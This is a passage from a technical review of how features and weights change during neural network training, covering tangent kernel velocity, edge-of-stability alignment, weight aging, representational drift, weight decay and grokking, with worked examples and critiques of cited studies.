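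### Does the scaffold bear the load?

To test how much the model depends on the carriers, Stecher and colleagues removed them from all layers at once and measured the increase in loss. For comparison, they also removed similar numbers of broad features that had not persisted, and of narrow features matched by layer and firing rate. The table gives the increases in nats, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

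| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Broad, not persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Narrow | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In Pythia-410M, where the measurements are more precise, the carriers matter more than either the narrow features or the broad features that didn't persist. Their measured effect is 2.2 times that of the narrow features. The paper emphasises a ratio of about 91 from Pythia-160M, but that ratio means little because the effect of the narrow features there is indistinguishable from zero, and dividing by it could give almost any number. The narrow features have a larger effect than these broad features in Pythia-410M, which reverses the order in Pythia-160M.

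In Pythia-160M, most carriers seem to have no effect on the loss. Removing 19 of the 51 raised the loss by 0.91 nats, about as much as removing all of them. These 19 mostly respond to things like broken characters, fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text, and separators in web pages. Removing the other 32, which include the features for word endings and for connectives such as "however", raised the loss by 0.001 nats. The confidence intervals are wide, but the result doesn't fit well with the idea that meaningful features support the rest of the model.

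The last of the four layers studied in Pythia-160M also has no carriers. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active features that the sparse autoencoder found there fell from 612 to 39. Training the autoencoder on ten times as much data didn't bring them back. At the end of the model's training, replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction did more damage than replacing them with their average. The model's loss kept falling throughout, so the number of features probably fell because the autoencoder failed to describe the layer's changed activations, not because the layer lost most of what it represented.

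### What co-firing can show

By the end of training, 64% of the active features in Pythia-160M and 53% of those in Pythia-410M were linked to the carriers, up from 31% and 23% at step 1,000. Two features are linked if the broader one is active on a large share of the tokens that activate the narrower one, and at least twice as often as expected by chance. The percentages include features linked to a carrier only through a chain of other features.

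Part of the increase in Pythia-160M comes from the failed layer. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the share of linked features rose from 45% to 62%, mainly because the total number of active features fell from 3,115 to 2,295. The number of linked features rose only from 1,396 to 1,415. Pythia-410M had no such collapse, so its increase is better evidence that newer features tend to fire within the contexts of older ones.

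Even so, these links don't show that one feature caused another to form. A feature for legal language and a feature for the word "plaintiff" will be active on many of the same tokens because "plaintiff" is common in legal texts. They would overlap even if each had developed without the other, or if the narrow feature had formed first. Stecher and colleagues describe the carriers as having "recruited" later features, but they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Removing carriers from the finished model can't show whether they helped later features form either, because it tests only what the model uses after training.

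The induction-head experiments suggest a better test. Researchers could suppress a group of future carriers during training, suppress an equally active group of other features in a second run, and compare which later features form. If the features linked to the carriers still appeared at the usual time, the carriers would merely have formed earlier, without helping to build them. If those features were late or missing only in the first run, that would suggest the carriers had helped to build them.

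## Do representations stop changing after the first epochs?

Studies of image networks have found that the tangent kernel changes fastest during the first few epochs. It keeps changing after that and continues to become more useful for the task, although some accounts conclude that representations are nearly fixed by then.

### Measuring how fast the kernel moves

The tangent kernel K(x, x′) describes how a training step on one example changes the output on another. For squared error and very small steps, Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, derive from this how the output on any example x changes:

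df(x)/dt = Σ K(x, xⱼ)(yⱼ − f(xⱼ))

The sum runs over the training examples xⱼ, whose correct outputs are yⱼ. Each remaining error changes the output at x in proportion to the kernel K. A change in K therefore changes how the network generalises from one example to another.

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, compared the kernels K and K′ of two checkpoints by their kernel distance:

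S(K, K′) = 1 − Tr(KK′ᵀ) / (|K| |K′|)

Tr(KK′ᵀ) is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |K| is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. The distance is therefore one minus the cosine similarity of the two matrices, treated as lists of numbers. Suppose K starts with 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere, meaning that two examples have no influence on each other. If the 0s become 0.5, the kernel has moved by 0.11. If every entry doubles instead, the distance is 0, because the measure ignores overall size.

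Kernel velocity is the distance covered over a short interval d, divided by d:

v(t) = S(K at time t, K at time t + d) / d

Fort and colleagues used an interval of 0.4 epochs.

### A fast phase and a slow one

They trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The kernel velocity started high and fell within a few epochs to a low but nonzero value. The usual training schedule lowers the learning rate at set epochs, which could by itself slow the kernel's change, so they repeated the CIFAR-10 run at a constant learning rate. The kernel again changed quickly at first and then slowly, at what they describe as a constant velocity. Other image networks, including some trained with Adam, behaved similarly.

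The velocity dropped at about the same time as the outcome of the run became less sensitive to chance. To test this sensitivity, Fort and colleagues copied the network at a chosen epoch and trained both copies to the end on different random batches. They then measured the error of networks whose weights were mixtures of the two final sets, w and w′:

barrier = max over α of error(αw + (1 − α)w′) − ½(error(w) + error(w′))

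with α between 0 and 1. Copies made at the start of training ended up with a high barrier between them, in separate low-error regions, or basins. If the network was two to five epochs old when they copied it, the barrier almost vanished. The barrier and the kernel velocity fell together, though this correlation doesn't show that one caused the other. The later they made the copies, the more the final predictions agreed, even after the barrier had gone.

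A further experiment tested how useful the kernel was at each stage. Fort and colleagues trained the network normally up to some epoch, when its weights were θ₀, and then replaced it with its linear approximation:

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

This model's kernel is fixed, so the rest of training can use only the features present at the switch. Switching after three or four epochs reduced test error to at most a third of what it was when switching at the start. But matching a normal run of 200 epochs required switching later, somewhere between epochs 30 and 90, so the kernel was still improving long after its velocity had dropped.

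This later improvement seems to depend on a high learning rate. Fort and colleagues trained the linearised models at a rate of 0.001 and the original network at 0.1. As a control, they continued training the original, nonlinear network at 0.001 from the same epochs. It beat the linearised model only if they lowered the rate in the first few epochs. When they lowered it later, the two performed about equally well, although the linearised model's kernel could not change.

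Improvement continues during the slow phase, up to epochs 30 to 90, but later accounts sometimes describe this phase as a standstill. Golikov and colleagues, for example, describe the kernel as almost constant, which fits the low velocity but leaves out the improvement.

### The same slowing on logarithmic axes

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) argued in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* that there is no separate slow phase. They extracted the kernel at many points in training, fitted each one to the full training set, and measured its test error. Unlike Fort and colleagues, they left out the term f(x; θ₀), which contains everything the network has learned by the switch. That term alone can make a linearised network do well late in training, so leaving it out gives a cleaner test of the kernel.

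The main task was to tell dogs from horses in 64,000 computer-generated images that resemble CIFAR-10. The kernel hardly improved during the first half of the first epoch. Its test error then fell along a straight line on a log-log plot of error against time, until the network misclassified fewer than 5% of its training images, after about 32 epochs. A second task, telling odd from even house numbers, gave a similar result.

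Vyas and colleagues point out that these results are compatible with the earlier ones. Suppose a kernel's test error is 20% after one epoch and halves whenever the training time quadruples.

| Epochs | Test error at the end | Average fall per epoch (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 10% | 3.3 |
| 4 to 16 | 5% | 0.42 |
| 16 to 64 | 2.5% | 0.05 |

On ordinary axes, this looks like a burst of learning followed by almost nothing. On logarithmic axes it is a straight line, with no point at which one phase gives way to another. In general, if the error is E = At^(−b), then

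d(ln E)/dt = −b/t

so the logarithm of the error follows scale-free slowing, and each doubling of training time cuts the error by the same percentage.

However, a kernel's test error measures how useful it is, not how far it has moved. Vyas and colleagues took the straight line as a sign that the kernel's change doesn't slow down, but how much a kernel improves doesn't have to match how far it moves. Taken at face value, the constant velocity that Fort and colleagues reported would mean steady change, whereas under scale-free slowing the speed would fall 40-fold between epochs 5 and 200. Both could be right if steady change describes the kernel's movement and scale-free slowing describes its usefulness.

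The result of Vyas and colleagues is more convincing because their setup favours lazy training. They scaled the network so that its kernel would stay fixed at infinite width. Golikov and colleagues explain that the scaling normally used in practice has no such fixed-kernel limit. With this usual scaling, the outgoing weights in a two-layer network with n neurons start at about 1/√n, but training changes them by amounts that don't shrink as n grows. The kernel, divided by n, therefore keeps changing even at infinite width.

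Vyas and colleagues also found that networks trained on more data end up with better final kernels. They trained networks on between 500 and about a million images, then fitted each final kernel to just 500 images. Performance improved with the number of training images, right up to a million. More data also helps less if the kernel is frozen early. According to their fitted exponents, doubling the data cuts an ordinary network's error by about 19%, but cuts the error of a kernel frozen after training on a fixed number of images by only 6% to 7%.

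The straight line ends when the kernel converges, which Vyas and colleagues say happens as the training loss approaches zero. They were interested only in what happens before that.

### Movement within a bounded region

Kernel velocity can stay constant even if the kernel isn't moving in a consistent direction. Kernel distance is based on a cosine, so for small angles it grows with the square of the angle between two kernels. Different kinds of movement therefore produce different patterns in kernel distance.

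| How the kernel moves | Distance over a short interval d | Distance from a fixed earlier kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Turns steadily in one direction | Proportional to d² | Keeps growing |
| Wanders at random | Proportional to d | Keeps growing |
| Fluctuates around a fixed kernel | Levels off as d increases | Levels off |

With a single fixed interval, all of these give a constant velocity. Random fluctuations can also hide a slow drift. If the kernel turns at a speed of c/t, the drift's contribution to the measured velocity falls as 1/t², so even small fluctuations soon exceed it.

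Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics*, made measurements that distinguish these cases. They trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST's handwritten digits. After about 2,000 steps, the distance between successive kernels fell to a low value, as in the earlier work. But this distance stayed below the same ceiling whatever interval they used between measurements. They also measured how far the kernel moved from its state at steps 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. Each time, the distance grew and then levelled off. They call this confinement the cone effect.

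A statistically stationary kernel, one that fluctuates around a fixed kernel, would be expected to produce this levelling off. But it should also be equally useful at any time, and this one seemed to get better. When Zhou and colleagues switched to linearised training at different steps, with 10,000 steps in total, later switches generally gave higher test accuracy, especially after step 2,000. They conclude that the second phase is not lazy. The evidence is suggestive, but their linearised models apparently kept what the network had already learned, so some of the gain may have come from the network's outputs rather than its kernel. A small drift towards better features, hidden by larger fluctuations, would explain both the levelling off and the higher accuracy.

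Zhou and colleagues report an exception to this pattern, in which the kernel kept changing and the two phases never separated. By contrast, *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) reports that the kernel of a vision transformer, a transformer for images, settled within 50 to 200 epochs of an 800-epoch run. That study followed only ten training examples and judged the later stability partly from colour maps, where a slow drift could easily go unnoticed.

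### The edge of stability

One possible reason a high learning rate keeps improving the kernel is that it limits the curvature of the loss. Suppose the loss along one direction in weight space is ½λw², where λ is the curvature. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η turns w into (1 − ηλ)w. If η is 0.1 and λ is 19, w becomes −0.9w, so it overshoots but shrinks. If λ is 21, w becomes −1.1w and grows with every step. The limit on the curvature is 2/η, which is 20 here.

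When a network trains on all its data at every step with a constant learning rate, the largest curvature of its loss often rises to this limit and then hovers around it. Researchers call this the edge of stability. For squared error, the largest curvature is nearly proportional to the kernel's largest eigenvalue, so the edge limits that eigenvalue too. The kernel can still change direction. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jiang, Cohen and Li, 2025) studies how it does so.

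They measured the kernel's alignment with the correct labels:

alignment = yᵀKy / (|y|² |K|)

where y lists the labels, +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The alignment is 1 if K = yyᵀ, so that training on one example helps every other example of its class and pushes the other class in the opposite direction. If 2,000 examples had no influence on each other at all, it would be about 0.02.

Jiang and colleagues trained several kinds of network to about the same loss at different learning rates, and higher rates gave better-aligned kernels. In two of the networks, they also compared periods when the curvature was falling back from the limit with periods when it was rising.

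| Network | Change in alignment while curvature fell | Change in alignment while curvature rose |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | +0.057 in 12 steps | −0.015 in 36 steps |
| Vision transformer | +0.021 in 55 steps | −0.010 in 240 steps |

Over these stretches of training, the kernel improved in short bursts and lost some of the improvement between them. A velocity averaged over many steps would not show this.

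A two-layer linear network shows why the learning rate matters. After a short initial period, its kernel is approximately

K = c²XᵀX + vvᵀ

where X contains the inputs, c is the size of the second layer's weights, and v lists the first layer's responses to the training examples. The network's outputs are cv. The term XᵀX only compares the raw inputs, while vvᵀ comes to reflect the labels, because cv has to match y. The largest curvature is roughly proportional to c², so the edge of stability caps c² at a value proportional to 1/η. If the learning rate doubles, the cap halves, and |v|² has to double for the outputs to still match the labels. The label term thus becomes four times as large relative to the input term. Once the network fits the labels exactly, this shift ends.

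Jiang and colleagues tested whether the pressure against high curvature causes the better alignment. They used the central flow, an equation for the smoothed path of gradient descent that adds a curvature penalty to ordinary gradient flow. When they removed the penalty partway through training, alignment stayed lower than when they kept it. This is stronger evidence than the timing of the bursts, because only the penalty differed.

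Most training uses small random batches, for which the curvature doesn't settle at a predictable limit and the cycles are hard to identify. Higher learning rates still improved alignment in their runs with batches of 256 and 1,024 examples. This result fits the low-learning-rate control of Fort and colleagues and suggests that lowering the learning rate during training also weakens one cause of late feature learning.

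### What the kernel shows about individual features

Kernel distance sums up the whole network in one number, and strong features dominate it. Suppose a kernel has two unrelated features with eigenvalues of 100 and 1. If training replaces the weaker feature with a new one, the kernel moves a distance of only 0.0001. If both features instead have an eigenvalue of 1 and one eigenvalue doubles, the distance is 0.05, although no feature has appeared or vanished. *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) found a similarly uneven kernel in a network trained on materials data, where fewer than ten directions had eigenvalues between a million and a billion.

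The kernel also covers only the examples researchers choose. A feature active on one input in 10,000 has a 90% chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000, so the kernel could miss its formation completely. Even a fixed kernel doesn't rule out every kind of feature learning. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that many tiny changes in single neurons can add up to a substantial change in a whole layer, so that features, suitably defined, evolve even in lazy training.

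The kernel's eigenvectors can provide more information than its velocity. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every example, as a feature does. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) tested whether the eigenvectors match the features in a small network that learned addition modulo 29. The network's features are known to be waves of different frequencies, some depending on the inputs a and b separately and others on their sum or difference. The kernel's two leading groups of eigenvectors matched these features almost perfectly. The second group scored 26.5 out of 28 for the sum features, compared with 1.8 for random directions.

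The sum features matched the kernel poorly at the start of training, and the match improved fastest around epoch 75, just as the network began to give correct answers on new examples. But the features for the separate inputs already matched the kernel before any training, so finding a feature in the kernel doesn't prove that the network learned it. In the trained language model Gemma-3-270M, Lin found that the leading eigenvectors matched grammatical features better than the main directions of variation in the activations did. These correlations don't show that the model relies on the features.

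Most of the evidence on how the kernel changes over time comes from image classifiers. In their one language task, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT-small on 1,024 film reviews, and higher learning rates again gave better alignment. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel of a sufficiently wide pre-trained transformer stays stable during fine-tuning. Neither result covers pre-training, when language models form most of their features.

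Memory is one obstacle to applying this analysis to language models. Lin calculates that storing the gradients for a model with 100 million parameters, 1,000 examples and 100 possible outputs would take 40,000 gigabytes, although the leading eigenvectors can be found without storing every gradient. Language models also see much of their training text only once, so a phase that ends after two to five epochs has no direct counterpart in their training. The features that Ge and colleagues tracked in Pythia changed direction most around step 1,000 and then rotated slowly, but step 1,000 is within the first 1% of training.

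## Do weights and features settle once the loss has flattened?

A slow-moving tangent kernel doesn't show whether the weights have settled. A more direct test holds the learning rate constant and measures the weights' mean-square displacement over t steps from several starting steps t_w, called waiting times. The displacement curves coincide if the movement is statistically stationary, but if the network is aging, the curves from later waiting times rise more slowly.

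In *Comparing Dynamics*, Baity-Jesi and colleagues applied this test from the physics of glass to deep networks. Their finding that the weights end up almost stationary depends on a correction for noise.

### A clock that runs on noise

Baity-Jesi and colleagues measured the noise in the gradients as D, the average squared difference between the gradient on one example and the gradient on the whole training set. A random walk driven by such noise covers a mean-square distance proportional to D × t. They therefore compared

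Δ(t_w, t_w + t) / D(t_w)

where Δ is the mean-square displacement. Suppose that the noise halves between two waiting times. In the next 1,000 steps the weights cover half the squared distance they covered before, but after the division the two curves coincide. Such a network is still slowing down if time means training steps. It is stationary only if time means accumulated noise.

The correction is approximate because it uses the noise at the start of each interval, and the noise keeps changing. In image networks deeper and wider than the main ones, the displacement grew in proportion to t, as in a random walk, but the corrected curves coincided less well. *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks* (2020) also reports that the weights depart from an ordinary random walk, spreading faster at first and more slowly later, in flatter regions of the loss.

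### Networks too small to fit their data

Only overparameterised networks, which have enough weights to fit their training data almost perfectly, reach the late stationary regime. When Baity-Jesi and colleagues cut one network from 10,000 hidden neurons to 10, its loss levelled off well above zero and its weights kept aging.

Herrera Segura, Montoya and Tapias (2022), in *Subaging in underparametrized Deep Neural Networks*, measured how strongly such small networks age. They chose a fixed displacement and recorded the time t* that the weights needed to cover it from each waiting time. At a constant learning rate, t* grew as a power of the waiting time:

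t* ∝ t_w^μ

For networks with three hidden layers of 7 to 17 neurons, trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, μ was about 0.71. The table shows what different values of μ mean.

| Exponent μ | Name | Time to cover the same distance when the network is ten times older |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stationary | Unchanged |
| 0.71 | Subaging | 5.1 times as long |
| 1 | Simple aging | 10 times as long |

Under simple aging, the weights would move equally far with each doubling of training time. With μ = 0.71 they slow down less, so each doubling should move them further than the last. This is an extrapolation, though, because the curves for different waiting times drew closer together over long intervals.

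Aging in glass suggests a landscape full of local minima that trap the system. Herrera Segura and colleagues found little support for this in neural networks. They trained three networks of about 70 weights each on a small problem from molecular physics. Earlier work had counted roughly 10, 1,000 and 10,000 minima for these networks, but all three aged with the same exponent. A chain with one neuron per layer and only two known minima behaved similarly. Baity-Jesi and colleagues likewise attribute the slowing in their large networks to a growing number of flat directions, along which the loss barely changes.

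In *Glassy dynamics near the interpolation transition in deep recurrent networks*, Hertz and Tyrcha (2025) studied networks near the boundary between too small and large enough to fit their training data. They trained recurrent networks, in which the activations at one chord feed into those at the next, to predict the next chord in 80 Bach chorales. Each network had two hidden layers of 30, 68 or 90 neurons each, and 68 was just about enough to fit the data. The learning rate averaged 0.0004 up to every waiting time, so a falling learning rate doesn't explain the slowing.

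In the smallest network, the displacement, corrected for noise at every stage, depended only on the ratio t/t_w, as in simple aging. In the other two, this stopped being true once the loss was close to its floor, and Hertz and Tyrcha take this as the end of aging. But they also report that the curves for the longest waiting times fell below the others when plotted against t/t_w. A stationary random walk would put them above, because at a longer waiting time the same ratio covers more steps and so more movement. Simple aging clearly ended in these two networks, but it is less clear that stationary movement replaced it. Each result comes from a single run.

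Like the small networks, language models have a training loss that stays far above zero. Pythia-1B was trained on nearly 300 tokens per weight. The neurons in Wilam's code model were replaced ever more slowly up to the last checkpoint, which is consistent with the idea that networks keep aging if they can't fit their data. But the small networks in these tests had at most tens of thousands of weights, so comparing them with language models is speculative.

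### What moves the weights when the loss is flat

In *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, Kerr Winter and Janssen (2025) separated the effect of noise from that of the loss. They first trained networks normally to tell odd digits from even ones. To control the noise, they then switched to gradient descent on all the data and added random noise of constant strength.

Networks large enough to fit the data showed no aging under this noise. With the noise turned off, their weights hardly moved. After 100,000 steps the mean-square displacement was about 10⁻¹⁶, below the precision of the stored numbers. The noise alone therefore determines whether such a network stays at rest or keeps moving indefinitely in a statistically stationary way. Smaller networks aged when the noise was weak, because the slopes of the loss still moved their weights, and stopped aging when the noise was strong enough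 to outweigh those slopes.

An average over all the weights can hide differences between layers. *Liquid and solid layers in a thermal deep learning machine* (2025) found that, in a simplified network built from two-valued units like those in models of magnets, the central layers reached equilibrium while layers near the input and output were still far from it.

Aging doesn't always lead a network to settle. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) compared copies of a run that separated at different times, on a task where good performance on new data comes late. Copies that separated at the start drifted apart in two stages, while those that separated after a waiting time of 100 or 1,000 stayed almost identical for a long period. According to the paper, this stable phase eventually ends and the network starts exploring again.

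### Moving weights and still features

Weights can change a lot without changing any feature. Suppose a ReLU neuron has incoming weights of 3 and 4 and an outgoing weight of 2. If the incoming weights double to 6 and 8 and the outgoing weight halves to 1, the neuron still responds to the same direction in the input and makes the same contribution to the output. But the mean-square displacement of its three weights is (9 + 16 + 1)/3, or about 8.7. Swapping two neurons, along with all their connections, also changes many weights without changing the network's function. Changing a weight attached to an input that is always zero doesn't affect the function either.

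Other movements do change the features, at least by some definitions. Rotating a linear layer, for instance, turns every feature direction but preserves the outputs and the angles between features. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by measuring displacement in weight space alone, so they have to track the representations too.

### How gradient noise turns features

In *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023) worked out what happens to the hidden layer of a linear network after it has learned its task. They trained the network to reproduce its input, using one new example per step from a fixed distribution and a penalty that kept the weights small. Rotating the hidden layer doesn't affect the loss, so the best solutions form a continuous surface in weight space.

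When noise pushes the weights off this surface, the gradient pulls them back, so their distance from it fluctuates with a fixed variance. Nothing pulls them back when they move along the surface. They therefore follow a random walk that never ends, and the hidden representations slowly rotate.

This drift is slow because it takes two stages. At a point exactly on the surface, no single example pushes the weights along it. One example first has to knock them off the surface, and only then can another example's gradient have a small sideways part. For inputs made of n independent, normally distributed numbers, the diffusion rate per step is

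D = η³γ⁴(n − 1)(n + 2) / (16(1 − γ))

where η is the learning rate and γ the strength of the penalty. (This D measures the turning of representations, not the gradient noise.) Two of the three factors of η come from squaring the step length, and the third comes from the variance of the distance off the surface.

After t steps, a representation has turned through a mean-square angle of about 2Dt. With three inputs and both η and γ at 0.1, a turn of about one radian, or 57 degrees, takes around 7 million steps. Lowering the learning rate η to 0.01 raises that to around 7 billion. Simulations of more than 10,000 copies of the network agreed closely with the theory and confirmed that representations of frequent inputs drift more slowly than those of rare ones.

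Some of the noise comes from parts of the input that the network has learned to ignore. Pashakhanloo (2025) showed this for several linear networks and one nonlinear network in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*. The nonlinear network was trained to output a position on a ring while six additional inputs carried only random numbers. Each hidden neuron came to respond to one stretch of the ring. Between steps 1.25 million and 5 million, the neurons switched to different stretches, although the network still output positions almost perfectly. Making the irrelevant inputs more variable sped up this switching.

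Pashakhanloo also compared the hidden layer's responses to every pair of positions, and the similarities stayed stable even though individual neurons kept changing what they detected. So whether the features had settled depends on whether they are defined by individual neurons or by the layer as a whole. A sparse autoencoder or crosscoder records directions, so it would register a rotation as change even if the rotation preserved these similarities. Some of the slow turning of feature directions late in Pythia's training may therefore be this kind of rotation, with no change in what the features mean.

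Performance stays stable only if the later layers adjust to drift in the earlier ones. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* tested this by freezing the last layer of a trained network and letting the hidden weights drift with no learning signal. Performance on new data became much worse. When the whole network kept learning, performance stayed good because the last layer continually adjusted to changes in the hidden layers.

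### Features can also change systematically

In these models, all the solutions with the lowest loss are equivalent, so the drift has no preferred direction. Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024), in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, studied a case where the solutions differ. They trained a network to predict what an agent would see next as it moved along a corridor, and added random noise to every update. The loss fell quickly and then stayed flat. Over a period that could be orders of magnitude longer than that fall, the number of active hidden units decreased, and the units that stayed active became more specific to one position.

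Ratzon and colleagues distinguish three overlapping phases.

| Phase | Length | Loss | Overall activity, such as the share of active units | What individual units respond to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the task | Short | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Directed drift | Long | Steady | Changes | Changes |
| Null drift | Endless | Steady | Steady | Changes |

Only null drift is statistically stationary. During directed drift the features change in a consistent way that the loss doesn't reveal.

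The drift gets its direction from the shape of the loss around the solutions. The loss there is like a valley whose floor is level but whose sides become gentler towards one end. Noise pushes the weights up one side, and the gradient brings them back down and slightly towards the gentler end. Over many steps, these small movements carry the weights to the flatter part of the valley. Once there is nowhere flatter to go, the movement loses its direction and only null drift remains.

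Ratzon and colleagues ran 1,151 simulations with different tasks, learning rules and types of noise. Nearly all of them showed fast learning followed by much slower directed movement. The strength of the noise could change the length of the slow phase by orders of magnitude. Without added noise, plain gradient descent produced no change after convergence, but Adam still produced directed drift, so an optimizer can itself supply the disturbance needed for drift.

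The type of noise also affects which features move. *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks* added several types of noise to convolutional image networks. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, produced the drift most like that in mouse visual cortex, where the most active directions changed most.

### Settling as a distribution

A weight can keep changing while the fraction of time it spends at each value settles. For example, a weight that alternates between 0.9 and 1.1 spends half its time at each in the long run. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) uses this idea to describe training that never reaches a fixed point. It looks for an invariant distribution over networks, one that stays the same when every network in it takes another training step.

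The weights may have many such distributions, and a run's starting point can determine which one it reaches. For example, two runs might learn the same features in different neurons, so their average weights would never agree. The paper therefore studies the function that the network computes. Under suitable conditions, some properties of that function can settle into the same distribution from any starting point, even when the weights don't.

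### Weight decay and how long weights remember

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, gives the weights a limited memory. At each step it shrinks every weight slightly before adding the update from the data:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηg

Here λ is the strength of the decay and g is the gradient from the data, or a rescaled version of it in optimizers such as AdamW. After t steps, the share of an old value that survives is

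(1 − ηλ)ᵗ ≈ e^(−ηλt)

so the memory lasts about 1/(ηλ) steps. With a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁴ and a decay of 0.1, that is about 33,000 steps. After 33,000 steps 37% of the old value is left, and after 100,000 steps 5%. Kerr Winter and Janssen derive the same exponential forgetting for a weight on which only the penalty and random noise act.

Such a weight reaches an equilibrium in which noise spreads it out as fast as decay draws it in. If the noise in g has variance σ², the weight's variance settles at about v = ησ²/(2λ), and its mean-square displacement over t steps is

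Δ = 2v(1 − e^(−ηλt))

whatever the waiting time. In the example, going from an interval of 1,000 steps to one of 2,000 almost doubles the displacement, just as in an unlimited random walk. Going from 100,000 steps to 200,000 adds only 5%. Someone with a short record would conclude that the weight was wandering off for good.

In Kerr Winter and Janssen's networks with a weight penalty, the displacement did level off, at roughly the size expected from the penalty alone. These networks also aged when the noise was weak, but they may still have been approaching equilibrium. Their learning rate of 0.001 and penalty of 0.01 give a memory of 100,000 steps, and the longest waiting time was only 150,000 steps.

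For weights that the data also constrain, 1/(ηλ) is an upper limit on how long the memory lasts. If the loss from the data has curvature h along some direction, the memory there lasts only 1/(η(λ + h)) steps. With h = 1, the memory in the example lasts about 3,000 steps instead of 33,000. A feature that lowers the loss can outlast the old weight values, because the gradient keeps rebuilding it.

Weight decay doesn't stop features from rotating either. Rotation leaves the overall size of the weights unchanged, so the penalty doesn't resist it. In Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's model, the penalty causes the drift. Without it, a network that reproduces every input perfectly would have no gradient noise. When the penalty is weak, doubling its strength γ makes features drift about 16 times as fast, because the drift rate contains γ⁴.

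### When the schedule stops the features

Lowering the learning rate slows drift far more than it shortens the steps. If drift is proportional to the cube of the learning rate, cutting the rate to a tenth slows drift a thousandfold. Hertz and Tyrcha measure time as the sum of the learning rates, which corrects for the shorter steps, but drift would still slow a hundredfold.

Suppose a feature would drift at a constant rate forever under a constant learning rate. If the learning rate instead falls linearly to zero, only 1/16 of the mean-square turning, about 6%, happens in the second half of the run. Scale-free slowing over a run as long as Pythia's gives almost the same share, although it would put much more of the change at the very beginning. If the learning rate falls as t^(−1/3), the drift rate falls exactly as 1/t, so a schedule can produce the c/t pattern in a network that would not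 slow down on its own.

The cubic law held in Pashakhanloo's simulations of linear networks at different constant learning rates, but it isn't universal. When noise pushes the weights directly along the surface of solutions, the drift is proportional to η², so cutting the learning rate tenfold slows the drift a hundredfold. Neither exponent necessarily applies to a language model trained with Adam, but both imply that features can seem to settle simply because the learning rate has fallen.

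A falling learning rate also prolongs the memory of old weights. Over 143,000 steps with the settings above, a weight that only decay acts on keeps 1.4% of its starting value if the learning rate is constant, and 12% if the rate falls linearly to zero. At a tenth of the original rate, the memory lasts 333,000 steps, which is longer than the whole run, so the weights stop moving before they reach the equilibrium for that lower rate.

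Learning-rate decay can't explain all slowing, because the tangent kernel of Fort and colleagues' image network also changed more slowly as training went on at a constant learning rate. It is less clear why the semantic structure of the language model OLMo-2-1B converged at the end of training, as its learning rate approached zero. The structure may have finished forming, or the decay may have stopped it from changing. Continuing from a checkpoint before the decay, once with the falling rate and once with a constant one, would separate the two explanations. If the structure kept changing only at the constant rate, the decay would explain its apparent convergence.

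## Why can features change long after the training data are fitted?

The drift in features after the loss flattens usually has little effect on performance. In grokking, however, a network fits its training data early, does badly on new data for a long time, and then learns to handle new data too, with no change to the data or the training settings. Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022, in small transformers trained on arithmetic.

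### Adding numbers on a circle

The standard example is modular addition. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, using the full training set at every step. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%. Accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around step 10,000, then rose to almost 100%.

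The researchers worked out what the finished network computes. It turns each number into a position on several circles, adds the angles, and gives each possible answer c a score close to a weighted sum of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

over five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the right answer, every cosine is 1, so with equal weights the score is 5. For an answer that is off by one, the waves largely cancel and the score is about −2. When the researchers removed the directions that carry these five frequencies from the last hidden layer, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random (4.73). Removing all the other frequencies from the output scores made the network slightly better.

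### Growth behind a flat curve

Nanda and colleagues knew the final solution, so they could look for it at earlier training steps. They used two progress measures, which are numbers that track a mechanism as it forms. The restricted loss measures the network's error when only the five frequencies are kept in its output, so it falls as the general solution becomes able to do the task on its own. The excluded loss measures the error on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

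| Steps | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 (memorisation) | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 (circuit formation) | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 (cleanup) | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network was replacing one solution with another for 8,000 steps, although its training and test curves looked as if it had stopped changing. The general solution was largely in place before test performance improved. Cleanup then removed the memorised structure, which had presumably been adding misleading scores on unseen pairs.

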